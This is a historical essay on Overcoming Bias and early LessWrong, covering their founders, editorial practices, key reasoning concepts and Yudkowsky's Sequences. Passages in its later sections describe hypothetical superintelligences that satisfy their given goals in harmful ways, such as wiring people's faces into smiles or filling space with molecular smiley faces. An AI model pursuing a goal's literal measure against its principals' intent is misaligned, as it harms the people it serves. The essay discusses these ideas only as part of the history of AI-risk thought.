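# Overcoming Bias and the Early Years of LessWrong, 2006 to 2013

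## Background: the ideas and groups that existed before 2006

Overcoming Bias and LessWrong were two websites about how people go wrong when they form beliefs and make decisions, and what they can do about it. The economist Robin Hanson opened Overcoming Bias, a group blog, in November 2006. Its most prolific writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, moved in early 2009 to a new community site, LessWrong (at first spelled "Less Wrong"). Both sites matter to the history of concern about AI because Yudkowsky also worked for a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, on the danger that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them. He taught reasoning largely so that more people could judge the argument that this could happen. Until about 2013, LessWrong was the main gathering place for those who took the danger seriously.

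The main dates, most of them from Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, are these:

- November 2006: Hanson opens Overcoming Bias, with backing from an Oxford institute.
- November and December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the blog how suddenly AI might overtake people.
- February and March 2009: LessWrong opens, with Yudkowsky's old posts as its first stock. Overcoming Bias becomes mainly Hanson's own blog.
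- February 2010: Yudkowsky starts "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", a serial fan fiction.
- May 2012: the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning in workshops, gets its name.
- 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scott Alexander, a popular LessWrong writer, starts a blog of his own. LessWrong's own short history puts the site's peak in 2011 to 2013 and its low point in 2016 and 2017.

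### The ideas

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement. Random errors tend to cancel out when many people judge the same thing, but a bias pushes most of them the same way, so asking more people does not help. The hope behind Overcoming Bias was that people who know the common patterns of error can work around them. The blogger nameandnature (2008), who recommended it to friends, described its purpose as self-help and social change.

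Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists whose work set off most of the research on such errors, published a famous example in 1983. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Then they asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent picked the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, but they still disagree about how much it reveals. Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics hold that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

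Yudkowsky cared about the Linda problem because it implies that each detail added to a forecast can make it more convincing while making it less likely to come true. He used the problem in a chapter on biases in judging global risks, and in August 2006 it came up in a long quarrel on one of his mailing lists. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) records the quarrel from the other side.

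Bayes' theorem is the rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In Bayes' theorem, P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it at all. Yudkowsky's guide to the theorem, dated January 2003 on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, begins with breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, and that the test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who do not. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, as do about 950 of the other 9,900. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 80 out of roughly 1,030, or 7.8 percent. Most people guess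 far higher because they look at the 80 percent and forget how rare the disease is.

The other three ideas concern the future. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. If each round went quickly, human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Yudkowsky and his correspondents usually used a broader and vaguer term, "the Singularity", for the point at which something smarter than people comes into existence.

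Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people. The capital F marks a technical sense of the word, which refers to the AI's goals rather than its manner. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length text from 2001, he treated making AI Friendly as a design problem that the builders have to solve before the machine becomes powerful.

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Either outcome would also prevent all later generations from existing or ruin their prospects, so Bostrom thinks even a small reduction in the risk is very valuable.

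### The founders and their two institutes

Hanson had studied physics and worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He was best known there for proposing that institutions use betting markets to make forecasts. Yudkowsky, twenty years younger, had left school after the eighth grade and taught himself. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, in September 1999, he asked other futurists how organisations like theirs had found their first funders and volunteers. In July 2000 he and two donors set up the Singularity Institute, which then employed him. Bostrom, a Swede, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risk. Overcoming Bias and LessWrong both carried his institute's name, and nameandnature called Overcoming Bias the institute's blog. Wei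 Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, gave a closer description of how LessWrong worked, telling another forum that the Oxford institute sponsored the site and that Yudkowsky in effect "owned" it.

### The Extropians list and SL4

Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had known one another's views for years from the Extropians' email list, which the Extropy Institute opened in 1991. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology, and most of them were libertarian. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* records that all three men wrote to the list. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and several of the cryptographers whose ideas led up to Bitcoin also wrote to it.

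Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrency and modern thinking about AI risk back to this one list. The case is good for the people involved. For example, *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wrote to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003, to Yudkowsky's later list SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from 2009. The case is weaker for the ideas, because the timeline of arguments that AI might bring catastrophe in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, ends in 1993, when the list was only two years old. Nobody can now check what members said in the list's early years, when it was open only to paying members and nobody kept an archive. When another member told Yudkowsky this in June 1999, he replied, largely in capitals, that people mourned the library of Alexandria while this went on in their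 own backyard.

By then Yudkowsky (1999) had already tried to start a better list. His April announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, relayed three complaints about the old one: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He planned to fix this by choosing the members. Applicants had to send their intended first post or some evidence of their worth, and he would remove anyone who could not spell, reason or keep to the subject. He set the standards by supply and demand. Because the movement had plenty of brains and little money, he would admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Members could object to errors of reasoning in each other's posts under a reserved subject tag, preferably naming the fallacy.

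The charter also barred members from discussing personal improvement techniques, whether a future was desirable in principle, and, with narrow exceptions, philosophy, ethics and morality. The aim was to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Less than nine years later, Yudkowsky was writing daily essays on most of these subjects because he had come to think nobody could work safely on AI without them.

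Yudkowsky's next mailing list, SL4, took its name from a scale he had invented for how much future a person can contemplate calmly. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* told readers they could find their own level by checking that lower levels seemed boring and higher ones flaky. The scale runs from the ordinary technology of the day to the Singularity, which is Shock Level 4, and the list was for people who had already reached that level. It began in 2000, not around 2001 as LessWrong's own history says. Rice dates the first message to 6 February 2000, and the archive holds a thread from that March about a warning by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, that new technologies might bring something like human extinction within two generations. Greg A (2000), the head of a software company, replied with the kind of post a moderator had to deal with,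 proposing to meet the danger by using his own company's technology to extend human control of the universe.

Yudkowsky kept the SL4 list to advanced topics. When he announced its first online chat in February 2002, he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, where going over the basics again was discouraged. Beginners could try the chat room, which SL4's page called "sometimes newbie-friendly". The rule suited people who already agreed on the basics, but the list gave everyone else no way to learn them.

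### From AI design to teaching reasoning

Yudkowsky at first thought that a superintelligence would be benevolent without anyone having to make it so. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote before the Singularity Institute existed, set a target date of 2010 and explained why 2005 would be better. In a December 2004 message to SL4, he counted his early belief about benevolence among his past mistakes. Once he had given it up, he no longer thought speed was obviously good, and he saw the AI's goals as the central problem. He went on designing minds for a time. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) divided a mind into five levels: program code, the senses, concepts, single thoughts and deliberation.

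According to LessWrong's account, Yudkowsky turned to teaching because of the people he argued with. On SL4 and in its chat room, he often complained that they could not think in ways he found obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem and failed, then went largely quiet to work on AI alone. That work went more slowly than he wanted, so he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required, hoping to find and train other researchers.

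In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir written some twenty years later, a former SL4 member recalls that many on the list came to believe AI was dangerous but found they could do nothing useful about it. The memoir says Yudkowsky became so frustrated with this member's attempts at basic Bayesian reasoning that he wrote his guide to Bayes' theorem. The former member thinks the group was intelligent enough but lacked good habits of thought. The memoir is vague about dates, and the former member has been around the community for more than twenty years, but has little to gain from the story.

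Yudkowsky gave an example of what he meant by bad thinking in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007). He wrote that people who heard about the problem of giving a superintelligence good goals tended to propose a solution on the spot, usually one simple goal that was meant to cover everything. Someone might propose, for instance, that the machine should maximise complexity. Asked what would happen to a mother's love for her child, the proposer answers that the relation between parent and child is very complex, so the machine will encourage it. But a machine that searched for the greatest complexity would look for something more complex and make that instead. The proposer stopped looking after finding an answer that sounded nice, which is the sort of error that the literature on bias describes. Yudkowsky took some of the blame, since he had earlier called an AI's main goal its "supergoal", and the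 word had led people to look for the grandest goal imaginable. In a comment under the post, he wrote that his chief difficulty in such discussions was "getting people to understand the question".

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted better-informed supporters as well as researchers. In his 2009 essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he argued that some causes need an unusually rational public even to get a hearing, and that his institute was an extreme case. He wrote that after "years of bogging down" he had given up and set to work on "creating rationalists".

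Nearly all of this comes from Yudkowsky or from people who came to agree with him, and a less flattering reading is possible. Failure to persuade people is weak evidence that they cannot reason. Even by the SL4 memoir's account, some of them remain unconvinced. Yudkowsky had also been wrong for years, by his own later judgement, about whether a superintelligence would be kind, so anyone on the Extropians list who doubted him on this at the time had been right. His change of work also looked odd to some who had taken the institute's stated purpose at face value. In December 2009 a LessWrong reader asked, in *A question of rationality*, why the man the institute paid to work on Friendly AI was doing something else.

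The turn was gradual, and the blog came late in it. Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' theorem appeared in 2003, and GreaterWrong dates his long essay on what makes an explanation good to 2005 and "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" to January 2006. That same month, a member of SL4 asked where to find a list of human failures of reasoning, and LaTorra (2006) referred him to a standard collection that Kahneman co-edited. Hanson opened Overcoming Bias that November, and Yudkowsky posted his first essay there within days. He was slow to bring up his main subject. A year into the blog, at the end of *Fake Utility Functions*, he warned readers that they were not yet ready to discuss Friendly AI as such and would need much more preparation.

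## How Overcoming Bias worked as an edited group blog

Hanson opened Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2006 with a post asking how people can better believe what is true. He agreed with the usual advice that learning more about a topic helps, but he thought people also had to deal with their overconfidence, their wishful thinking, and their habit of assuming they had already corrected for both. He proposed that contributors spend "a bit less effort on each specific topic" and a bit more on becoming less biased in general. They could write about common patterns of self-deception, statistical methods, software, or institutions that discourage bias, and about other subjects that illustrated a bias well.

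### The puzzle of disagreement

Hanson came to this plan from his academic work on why people disagree. Two people who think each other honest and intelligent will often argue, learn exactly what the other believes, and keep their original opinions. This is odd, because if I think you are as good a judge as I am, your opinion should count as evidence about as much as my own does.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explained the puzzle with a story about a car. (Tyler Cowen is an economist at Hanson's university.) John and Mary look out of different windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary knows that either of them could be mistaken, so if she only wants to be right about the car, she has no reason to trust her glimpse more just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them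 should give her glimpse more weight. After trading opinions for a while, they should agree.

The economist Robert Aumann proved a general version of this in 1976. Suppose John estimates the car's age at X years and Mary at Y, and each is fully aware of both estimates. Let C be the set of all possible situations in which that is so. John might have different reasons in different situations within C, but his estimate is X in every one of them. So if he knew only that the true situation was somewhere in C, he would still estimate X. By the same reasoning, Mary would estimate Y. But now they have exactly the same information. If people with the same information must hold the same beliefs, then

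X = E(age | C) = Y

where E(age | C) is the expected age of the car for someone who knows nothing except C.

Later theorists relaxed most of Aumann's assumptions and got similar results. John and Mary can be imperfect reasoners, and they need not be certain that they have understood each other, since a small chance of misunderstanding allows only a small difference of opinion. Hanson showed that if John says six years and Mary replies three, she should be unable to predict whether his next figure will be above or below three. In real arguments, she can usually predict that it will be above.

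The assumption that does matter is a common prior, which means that people with the same information must believe the same thing. People who start from different assumptions can disagree forever without any mistake in reasoning. Cowen and Hanson asked which starting assumptions people accept in others, rather than which are rational. They looked for the answer in common complaints, such as those about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator who gives his own son a prize. These complaints suggest that people disapprove of anyone who assumes, without much evidence, that his own judgment is better. Yet most people seem to assume this about themselves. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

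Human DNA is far too small to hold a detailed opinion on every topic people argue about, but it could hold the single belief "I reason better than others". Cowen and Hanson thought that this belief, combined with the accidents of mood and framing that shape first impressions, would be enough to produce endless disagreement. They concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, by which they meant that people break a standard they apply to others and usually deceive themselves about it, not that people lie.

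The theorem is much better supported than the charge of dishonesty, which depends on inferring people's standards from their complaints. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected on the blog in its third week that some disagreements may be reasonable, because people have evidence and insights they cannot communicate. Cowen and Hanson had a partial answer, since John and Mary need only exchange opinions, not reasons. But the answer works only if each trusts the other's judgement, which is often what they are arguing about. Cowen and Hanson also admitted that people who learn the theory go on disagreeing as before.

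If they were right about the cause, more facts about the car would not end most arguments, and people would do better to reconsider how much they trust their own reasoning. In a talk that the economics site Econlib summarised, Hanson extended this to anyone who supports a cause. He argued that the people who disagree with them are usually more right than they think, so they should join the cause of overcoming bias before any other. Several of the blog's contributors already knew the argument. The paper thanks Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the programmer Hal Finney and the investor Peter McCluskey for comments, and all four wrote for the blog in its first month.

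### From draft to comments

Hanson preferred to call the site a forum. *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery* (2006), by contributor Chris Masse, quotes Hanson's explanation to him that people on a forum talk mainly to each other and do not mind if others listen, whereas bloggers write for an audience. At first the contributors did talk to each other. On 25 November Bostrom defined a bias as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson suggested "cheaply avoidable error" as a more useful meaning, and Yudkowsky argued that it was better to start from the errors psychologists had observed than from a definition.

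Anyone could comment on most posts, but Hanson chose who could write them. An outsider who wanted to write for the blog had to email him a link to a thoughtful essay on its subject. The essay could already have appeared elsewhere. One would-be contributor wrote on the blog that an essay seemed a strange test for a site of mostly short posts, and asked whether three sample posts would do instead.

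At first, contributors could publish their own posts. Hanson then announced an editorial board of himself, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. After that, most contributors had to submit drafts, and any one of the three could approve a draft for publication. The editors wanted short, direct posts with a clear thesis and some support for it, such as a real example or a quotation. They welcomed controversy, but not tangents meant to start a quarrel.

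The announcement drew objections. One commenter expected contributors outside the board to take their essays to other blogs, since nobody likes to need approval. The commenter thought it would be better to speak to the few whose posts were weak. Another asked for a regular list of links to the rejected drafts so that readers could see how the moderation was working. Others supported the change because weak posts wasted their time. Hanson said his concern was quality and focus. He also said he missed the conversation among equals on the old mailing lists, which was his main reason for setting up a forum rather than his own blog. Editing for quality conflicted with that kind of conversation, because a contributor who wanted to answer a colleague in a post now had to wait for an editor.

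Hanson also wanted the site to attract a wider public. In *Contributors*, he asked authors to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience and to keep them to "a screenful of text or less". He thought readers would leave if they saw mainly technical discussion of probability, and that the blog would not seem serious about overcoming biases if it rarely tackled particular ones and hard cases. He pointed out that even the most technical papers have an abstract of about a hundred words. If an idea needed more room, an author could post a summary with a link to the full paper or split the idea across several posts.

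Commenters had to be polite, stay on topic and keep their comments fairly short. The blog's *About* page, as it stood some years later, limited comments to fewer than 500 words and normally allowed any one person no more than two of the ten most recent. Longer comments and general discussion belonged in a monthly open thread. The editors also deleted comments. One persistent critic of Yudkowsky reported losing three comments on Hanson's posts and none on Yudkowsky's, but still approved of the practice because it kept busy, thoughtful people reading.

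### The authors

Masse wrote that the blog would have 14 authors and that five of them, including himself, came from the field of prediction markets, the betting markets that Hanson had long promoted. Hanson told a reader that at least four contributors were professional philosophers. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), an early notice published elsewhere, named Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, McCluskey and Yudkowsky. Only Bostrom among them was a professional philosopher.

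A few dozen people eventually wrote for the blog, most of them rarely. The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page lists the first 48 posts, which appeared in 25 days. Hanson wrote 24 of them, Finney nine and Yudkowsky five, and six other people wrote the remaining ten. By late 2007 only eight people had written ten or more posts: Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, the economists David Balan and James Miller, and the statistician Andrew Gelman. Hanson and Yudkowsky each wrote five of the ten posts from late August 2008 in Overcoming Bias' *Monthly Archives* (2008).

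The two wrote very differently. In "Top Teachers Ineffective", from that August, Hanson quoted a study which found that pupils at private schools did no better in mathematics and science when their teachers were fully certified. The day before, he had reported that doctors from top medical schools do not have healthier patients. He suggested that both findings arise because people pay for such teachers and doctors mainly to associate with impressive people, and would rather not admit it. The post takes a minute or two to read. A few days later, Hanson gave much the same explanation for why diners put up with mislabelled sushi.

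Yudkowsky's "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness", from the same week, continues an earlier post of his. He asked why anyone would propose building a superintelligence by rewarding it for making people smile, when it might do so by wiring their faces into permanent smiles. He guessed that people were using qualitative reasoning, which means working out only the direction of an effect. This is enough for boiling water, because a cook who knows that more heat makes it boil faster can turn up the burner and watch the pot. It is much less safe with a machine that may find some other way to produce smiles. Yudkowsky continued the discussion in another post the next day. Readers who had missed earlier posts could get lost, and nameandnature, who liked the blog, could not work out what the series on morality was meant to show. The same reader valued the commenters, who told the self-taught Yudkowsky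 when he was going over old ground or had missed the standard arguments against his position.

Neither man kept closely to the plan in the opening post. In March 2007 a critic who admired the blog pointed out, in the POSIWID blog's *Overcoming Bias* (2007), that the contributors to Overcoming Bias tended to discuss the causes of bias rather than the remedies, and other people's biases rather than their own. This fairly describes Hanson's post on teachers. He argues there that parents and patients deceive themselves and that the media go along with them, but he does not ask whether he might be deceiving himself too.

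### Readers, and the need for a post a day

Hanson reported in *Overcoming Bias After One Year* (2007) that the blog had received half a million distinct reader visits and more than 12,000 comments. It had carried a little over two posts a day, so each post drew about 16 comments on average. Around the same time, Cowen (2007), in *Expert Sitings*, recommended it to readers of *Foreign Policy* for its "daily tips" on beating one's biases. In *Whither OB* (2008), which GreaterWrong dates to 17 November, Yudkowsky reported more than a quarter of a million pageviews a month. A visit can include several pageviews, so comparing the visit and pageview figures does not show how fast the readership grew.

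The most popular post came from a reader, Kai Chang. *My Favorite Liar* described a finance professor who told his students on the first day that each lecture would contain one lie for them to catch. The early lies were obvious, but some later ones were so subtle that nobody found them during the lecture. The students then went over their notes in study groups, and the professor gave the answer the following Monday. After the hardest lecture of the term, they spent a weekend going through their notes and came back with theories, all of which the professor rejected. He told them the lie was his statement on the first day that every lecture would contain one.

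A reader submitted the post to the link-sharing site Reddit, where it got 1,050 votes. *Lying, deceit and effective teaching*, from a university teaching centre in Alaska (UAF), later cited it as an example of useful deceit in the classroom. Yudkowsky took its success as a sign of what readers could contribute, and wondered what the blog would be like if a tenth of them each supplied one story as good. But the story had already appeared on Chang's own blog, and Casnocha (2006) had quoted it from there in *My Lecture Will Contain One Lie*, after hearing Chang tell it three times. Most people do not have a second story that good, and Overcoming Bias needed a new post every day.

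Occasional authors could not supply that many posts. Peter McCluskey, in *New blog* (2006), told his own readers that he planned to write for Overcoming Bias "somewhere between once a month and once a week". At that rate, publishing one post a day would require between seven and thirty authors like him. Hanson wrote six posts a week for much of the first year, and Yudkowsky wrote one a day from August 2007, so together they supplied nearly two posts a day.

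Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could keep this up. On the blog's first anniversary, Hanson cut back to three posts a week. He wrote that blogging took time and had turned out to be "less of a conversation than I'd hoped", even among the blog's own authors. Yudkowsky treated his daily deadline as an experiment in writing faster, which he calls "a smashing success" on his own site's *Overcoming Bias* page. The posts for November 2007 came to 40,965 words, or nearly 1,400 a day, far more than the screenful Hanson had asked for. In August 2008 Yudkowsky took a break of up to a week, his first in over a year, because long posts left him too little time to recover before the next one was due.

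By November 2008 Hanson was planning to post less again, and Yudkowsky wanted to stop posting daily. Yudkowsky calculated that the blog would need seven people who could each write a good post every week. It could have published more submissions from readers, but someone had to choose among them. He and Hanson, who were the editors, had no time for this because they were also the main authors and had their own posts to write.

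He invited suggestions, and was already leaning towards a second site where readers could post and vote. Many readers replied that they did not need a post a day. Some were months behind, and several would have been happy with one good post a week. But several said they came for Yudkowsky and Hanson, and one called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show", with occasional guest hosts. Another was tempted by the idea of seven weekly authors and wondered about becoming one, but later wrote in the same discussion that they "really shouldn't commit to anything".

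## How Yudkowsky's daily posts led from everyday reasoning to AI

Yudkowsky's essays for Overcoming Bias became known as the Sequences because most belong to series in which each essay relies on earlier ones. In *What's in the circle of influence?*, a reader, Zahra (2009), numbered 661 of Yudkowsky's posts in order, from November 2006 to the notice that LessWrong was open for posting. The count includes meetup announcements and collections of quotations, so perhaps 600 were essays. Zahra planned to summarize each post in one sentence and got as far as number 27.

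### A course in daily instalments

Yudkowsky typically opened an essay with a story or an experiment, pointed out a mistake in it and gave the mistake a memorable name. He could then bring the whole idea into later essays with a link. He also marked many posts as a "Followup to" an earlier one. In 2008 Andrew Hay generated a map of these connections, which Yudkowsky shared in *Eliezer's Post Dependencies; Book Notification; Graphic Designer Wanted*. On his site, Yudkowsky (2008) called the material "heavily interdependent" and suggested reading it in date order.

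The links let him use a long argument in few words. He expects readers of a single sentence in *Value is Fragile*, from January 2009, to know the difference between means and ends, how stupid natural selection is, and why an animal that carries out its adaptations is not trying to maximise its fitness. Each of these has its own essay from November 2007. Regular readers could understand the sentence at once, but newcomers needed several evenings of reading before they could judge it, and anyone who objected might find the answer in another essay.

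Yudkowsky planned some of the order in advance. He meant to post *Fake Utility Functions*, his essay against giving an AI one simple goal, on 1 November 2007, but then decided that readers needed more preparation. According to *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a commentary, this meant essays on evolution, on how people lose sight of their purposes, and on how enthusiasm for one big idea reinforces itself. By Zahra's list, the preparation took 35 posts, and the essay came out on 6 December. The day before, in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have been "utterly doomed" if he had tried to write it all as one publication.

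*Fake Utility Functions* makes the fairly modest claim that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple goal, any more than to compress a large computer file to 10 bits. When a reader asked where all this was going, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had no grand conclusion to spring on anyone. He was gradually building up the ability to understand what the problem of Friendly AI is.

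He posted irregularly until the summer of 2007. After that the main groups of essays ran roughly as follows, with some overlap.

| Dates | Main subject | An essay from the group |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2007 | What makes a belief or an explanation more than words | "Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)" |
| September and October 2007 | Particular biases, and arguing backwards from a conclusion | "The Bottom Line" |
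| November 2007 | Evolution and the origin of human values | "Thou Art Godshatter" |
| December 2007 | Enthusiasm, conformity and cults | "Affective Death Spirals" |
| January 2008 | Probability and choice | "The Allais Paradox" |
| February and March 2008 | How words mislead | "Disputing Definitions" |
| March and April 2008 | Separating the world from our picture of it | "Mind Projection Fallacy" |
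| April to June 2008 | Quantum mechanics and the limits of scientific method | "Many Worlds, One Best Guess" |
| June to August 2008 | Morality, and minds unlike ours | "The Design Space of Minds-In-General" |
| September and October 2008 | Yudkowsky's own past mistakes, and ethical rules | "My Childhood Death Spiral" |
| October to December 2008 | Intelligence as a search for good outcomes, and the debate with Hanson | "Measuring Optimization Power" |
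| December 2008 and January 2009 | What a good future would be like | "31 Laws of Fun" |

Some of the boundaries between topics were drawn later. LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles*, for instance, lists "0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities" under two headings, one on absolute certainty and one on changing your mind. Yudkowsky used the physics posts to make a point about evidence. He argued that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is clearly the best one, although no available experiment can separate it from its rivals, and that good reasoners should be able to see this without waiting for one. He thought people who have to get a superintelligence right at the first attempt would need the same skill. Many physicists reject his claim about many-worlds, which made it a risky example.

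AI itself came late. His first long post on the intelligence explosion is number 394 in Zahra's list, about three-fifths of the way through.

### How much of it was new

Scott Alexander came to the Sequences with a degree in philosophy and still found them exciting. In *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, Alexander (2014) wrote that they now looked to him like a very well-written introductory philosophy course. Other people had likewise told him that they remembered the essays as a revelation but found them obvious when they reread them.

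This set off an argument in the comments about who had thought of the ideas. One reader, Brian, said that Kahneman's work would cover about 70 percent of the psychology, and that some social psychology and Richard Dawkins would fill most of the gaps. In reply, Yudkowsky estimated that about 60 percent of the ideas were standard in at least one academic field, that a determined reader could find another 25 percent well developed elsewhere, and that 15 percent were original. In the psychology, he estimated that 98 percent of the experiments, 95 percent of the hypotheses and more than half of the interpretation were standard.

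Yudkowsky thought the Sequences had about the same mix of new and existing ideas as an ordinary academic paper, and that people who called them unoriginal were mainly showing off their independence from him. He also claimed credit for choosing what to write about and how to group it. Paul Crowley, who had called the Sequences unoriginal, now agreed with him but thought the posts should have been clearer about it. An anonymous reader was less impressed, having slowly discovered that philosophers such as Daniel Dennett had already published many of the ideas that had seemed most profound. Another reader, peterdjones, complained that LessWrong simplified philosophy by ignoring the arguments for views it rejected, which was "like condensing a long book by tearing out pages".

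Yudkowsky's percentages are only his impression, since nobody has counted. He added that perhaps two-thirds of the borrowed material had decent attribution, which would mean that more than a quarter of the Sequences was other people's ideas without proper credit. He blamed the pace of a post a day, and said that if he had aimed for journal quality he would have written nothing. That may be true, but many readers could not tell which 15 percent of the Sequences was new, a distinction that a journal paper has to make clear.

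Yudkowsky's essays on AI were harder to check than his essays on psychology. Other people had discovered the conjunction fallacy, and a reader who checked his account of it would have found a large literature. His claims about superintelligence had far less research behind them, so a reader who had learned to trust him on psychology had little independent way to check whether he was as reliable on AI.

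### From a magazine cover to "Value is Fragile"

*Mind Projection Fallacy*, from March 2008, starts with the covers of old science fiction magazines, where an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky doubted that a creature with a different evolutionary history would want her. Attractiveness depends on who is looking, but he guessed that the artist had thought of it as a property of the woman, like her height, and so had never asked what the alien found attractive. Yudkowsky took the name of the error from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who complained that people treat probabilities as properties of objects, when probabilities describe what somebody knows.

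Some readers replied that the covers reflect what the human buyer likes, not what the alien likes. In the comments on *[SEQ RERUN] Mind Projection Fallacy*, part of a later series in which LessWrong users reread the essays in order, another reader said that Yudkowsky had got Kant backwards. Yudkowsky had accused Kant of projecting the mind's idea of space onto the world, but Kant had argued that space belongs to the mind. Neither objection undermines the general lesson. If "worthwhile" works like "attractive", a machine clever enough to understand a worthwhile future need not care about one.

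Some philosophers would dispute that "if", because they think there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational being would recognise and act on. Yudkowsky argued against them in other essays that summer, saying that for any argument there could be a mind that it would not persuade.

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, from June 2008, argues that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Animals, plants and bacteria all use essentially the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, because evolution keeps parts that much else has come to depend on. AI designers don't have this constraint. A summary quoted by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds-In-General* compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that is not a duck, to make the point that nobody can say what AIs in general will want. In the discussion there, one reader objected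 that nobody picks an AI's design at random.

Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, from November 2007, gives a historical example of people expecting an alien process, evolution, to share their tastes. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would restrain their breeding to avoid running out of prey. But a predator that breeds freely leaves more descendants than one that holds back, so restraint dies out except under extreme conditions. The biologist Michael J. Wade later created such conditions in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting groups of insects in which few reached adulthood. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to breed less.

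*Anthropomorphic Optimism*, from August 2008, asks why the earlier biologists had not thought of cannibalism. Yudkowsky answered that people consider the solutions they like best first. This works well for persuading a tribe, whose members share most of the same preferences. Natural selection has no such preferences, and cannibalism satisfied the experimenter's rule. Someone who asks how a superintelligence would carry out its instructions is likely to make the same mistake, by stopping at the first method a decent person would choose.

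The essay usefully extends the magazine cover example. The artist only misjudged what the alien wanted, but the biologists knew what evolution was selecting for and still wrongly predicted how it would get there. The example shows only that a search process can find horrible solutions, not that it usually will. Also, people design an AI and can test it, whereas nobody designed natural selection.

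*Thou Art Godshatter*, also from November 2007, explains why people want so many different things. Yudkowsky wrote that a sensible engineer in evolution's place would have made creatures who cared only about spreading their genes. They would eat because they knew food helps them reproduce, and would refuse sweets once sweets became harmful. Older women would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were too ill to be worth feeding. But evolution could not build minds that good at reasoning about distant consequences. Our ancestors instead evolved separate desires that happened to help them reproduce at the time, such as a taste for sugar. We now value these things for themselves, even when they do nothing for our genes. If this is right, human values are a long list with a complicated history, and no short formula will generate them.

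Perhaps a machine could learn the list from examples. In *Magical Categories*, from August 2008, Yudkowsky used some arithmetic to show why this is harder than it looks. Take black-and-white images, 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, and each pixel has two possible values, so

number of possible images = 2^65,536

Now suppose a machine has to learn a concept, such as "smile", which sorts every image into yes or no. Since each image can go either way,

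number of possible concepts = 2^(2^65,536)

Each labelled example rules out only half of the concepts that remain. A million examples halve the number a million times, which subtracts only a million from an exponent of 2^65,536. The machine can therefore learn only if it already tends to prefer certain concepts to others, which researchers call its inductive bias. A machine whose bias differs from ours may agree with us on every training picture but disagree about something new. Yudkowsky worried that a machine trained to value smiling people might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces.

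The arithmetic proves that a learner needs a bias, but it doesn't show whether that bias will be bad. Most children learn the word "dog" from a few examples, even though the same calculation applies to them.

*Value is Fragile* combines these ideas. Yudkowsky wrote that its thesis relied on more of his earlier posts, about 75 percent of them, than any other statement he could pick. The thesis is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality and the standards people use to improve it. This allowed for future beings that look and think differently from us. He was happy to imagine a galaxy full of strange creatures with incomprehensible pleasures, but thought that even this would happen only if something with values like ours worked to bring it about.

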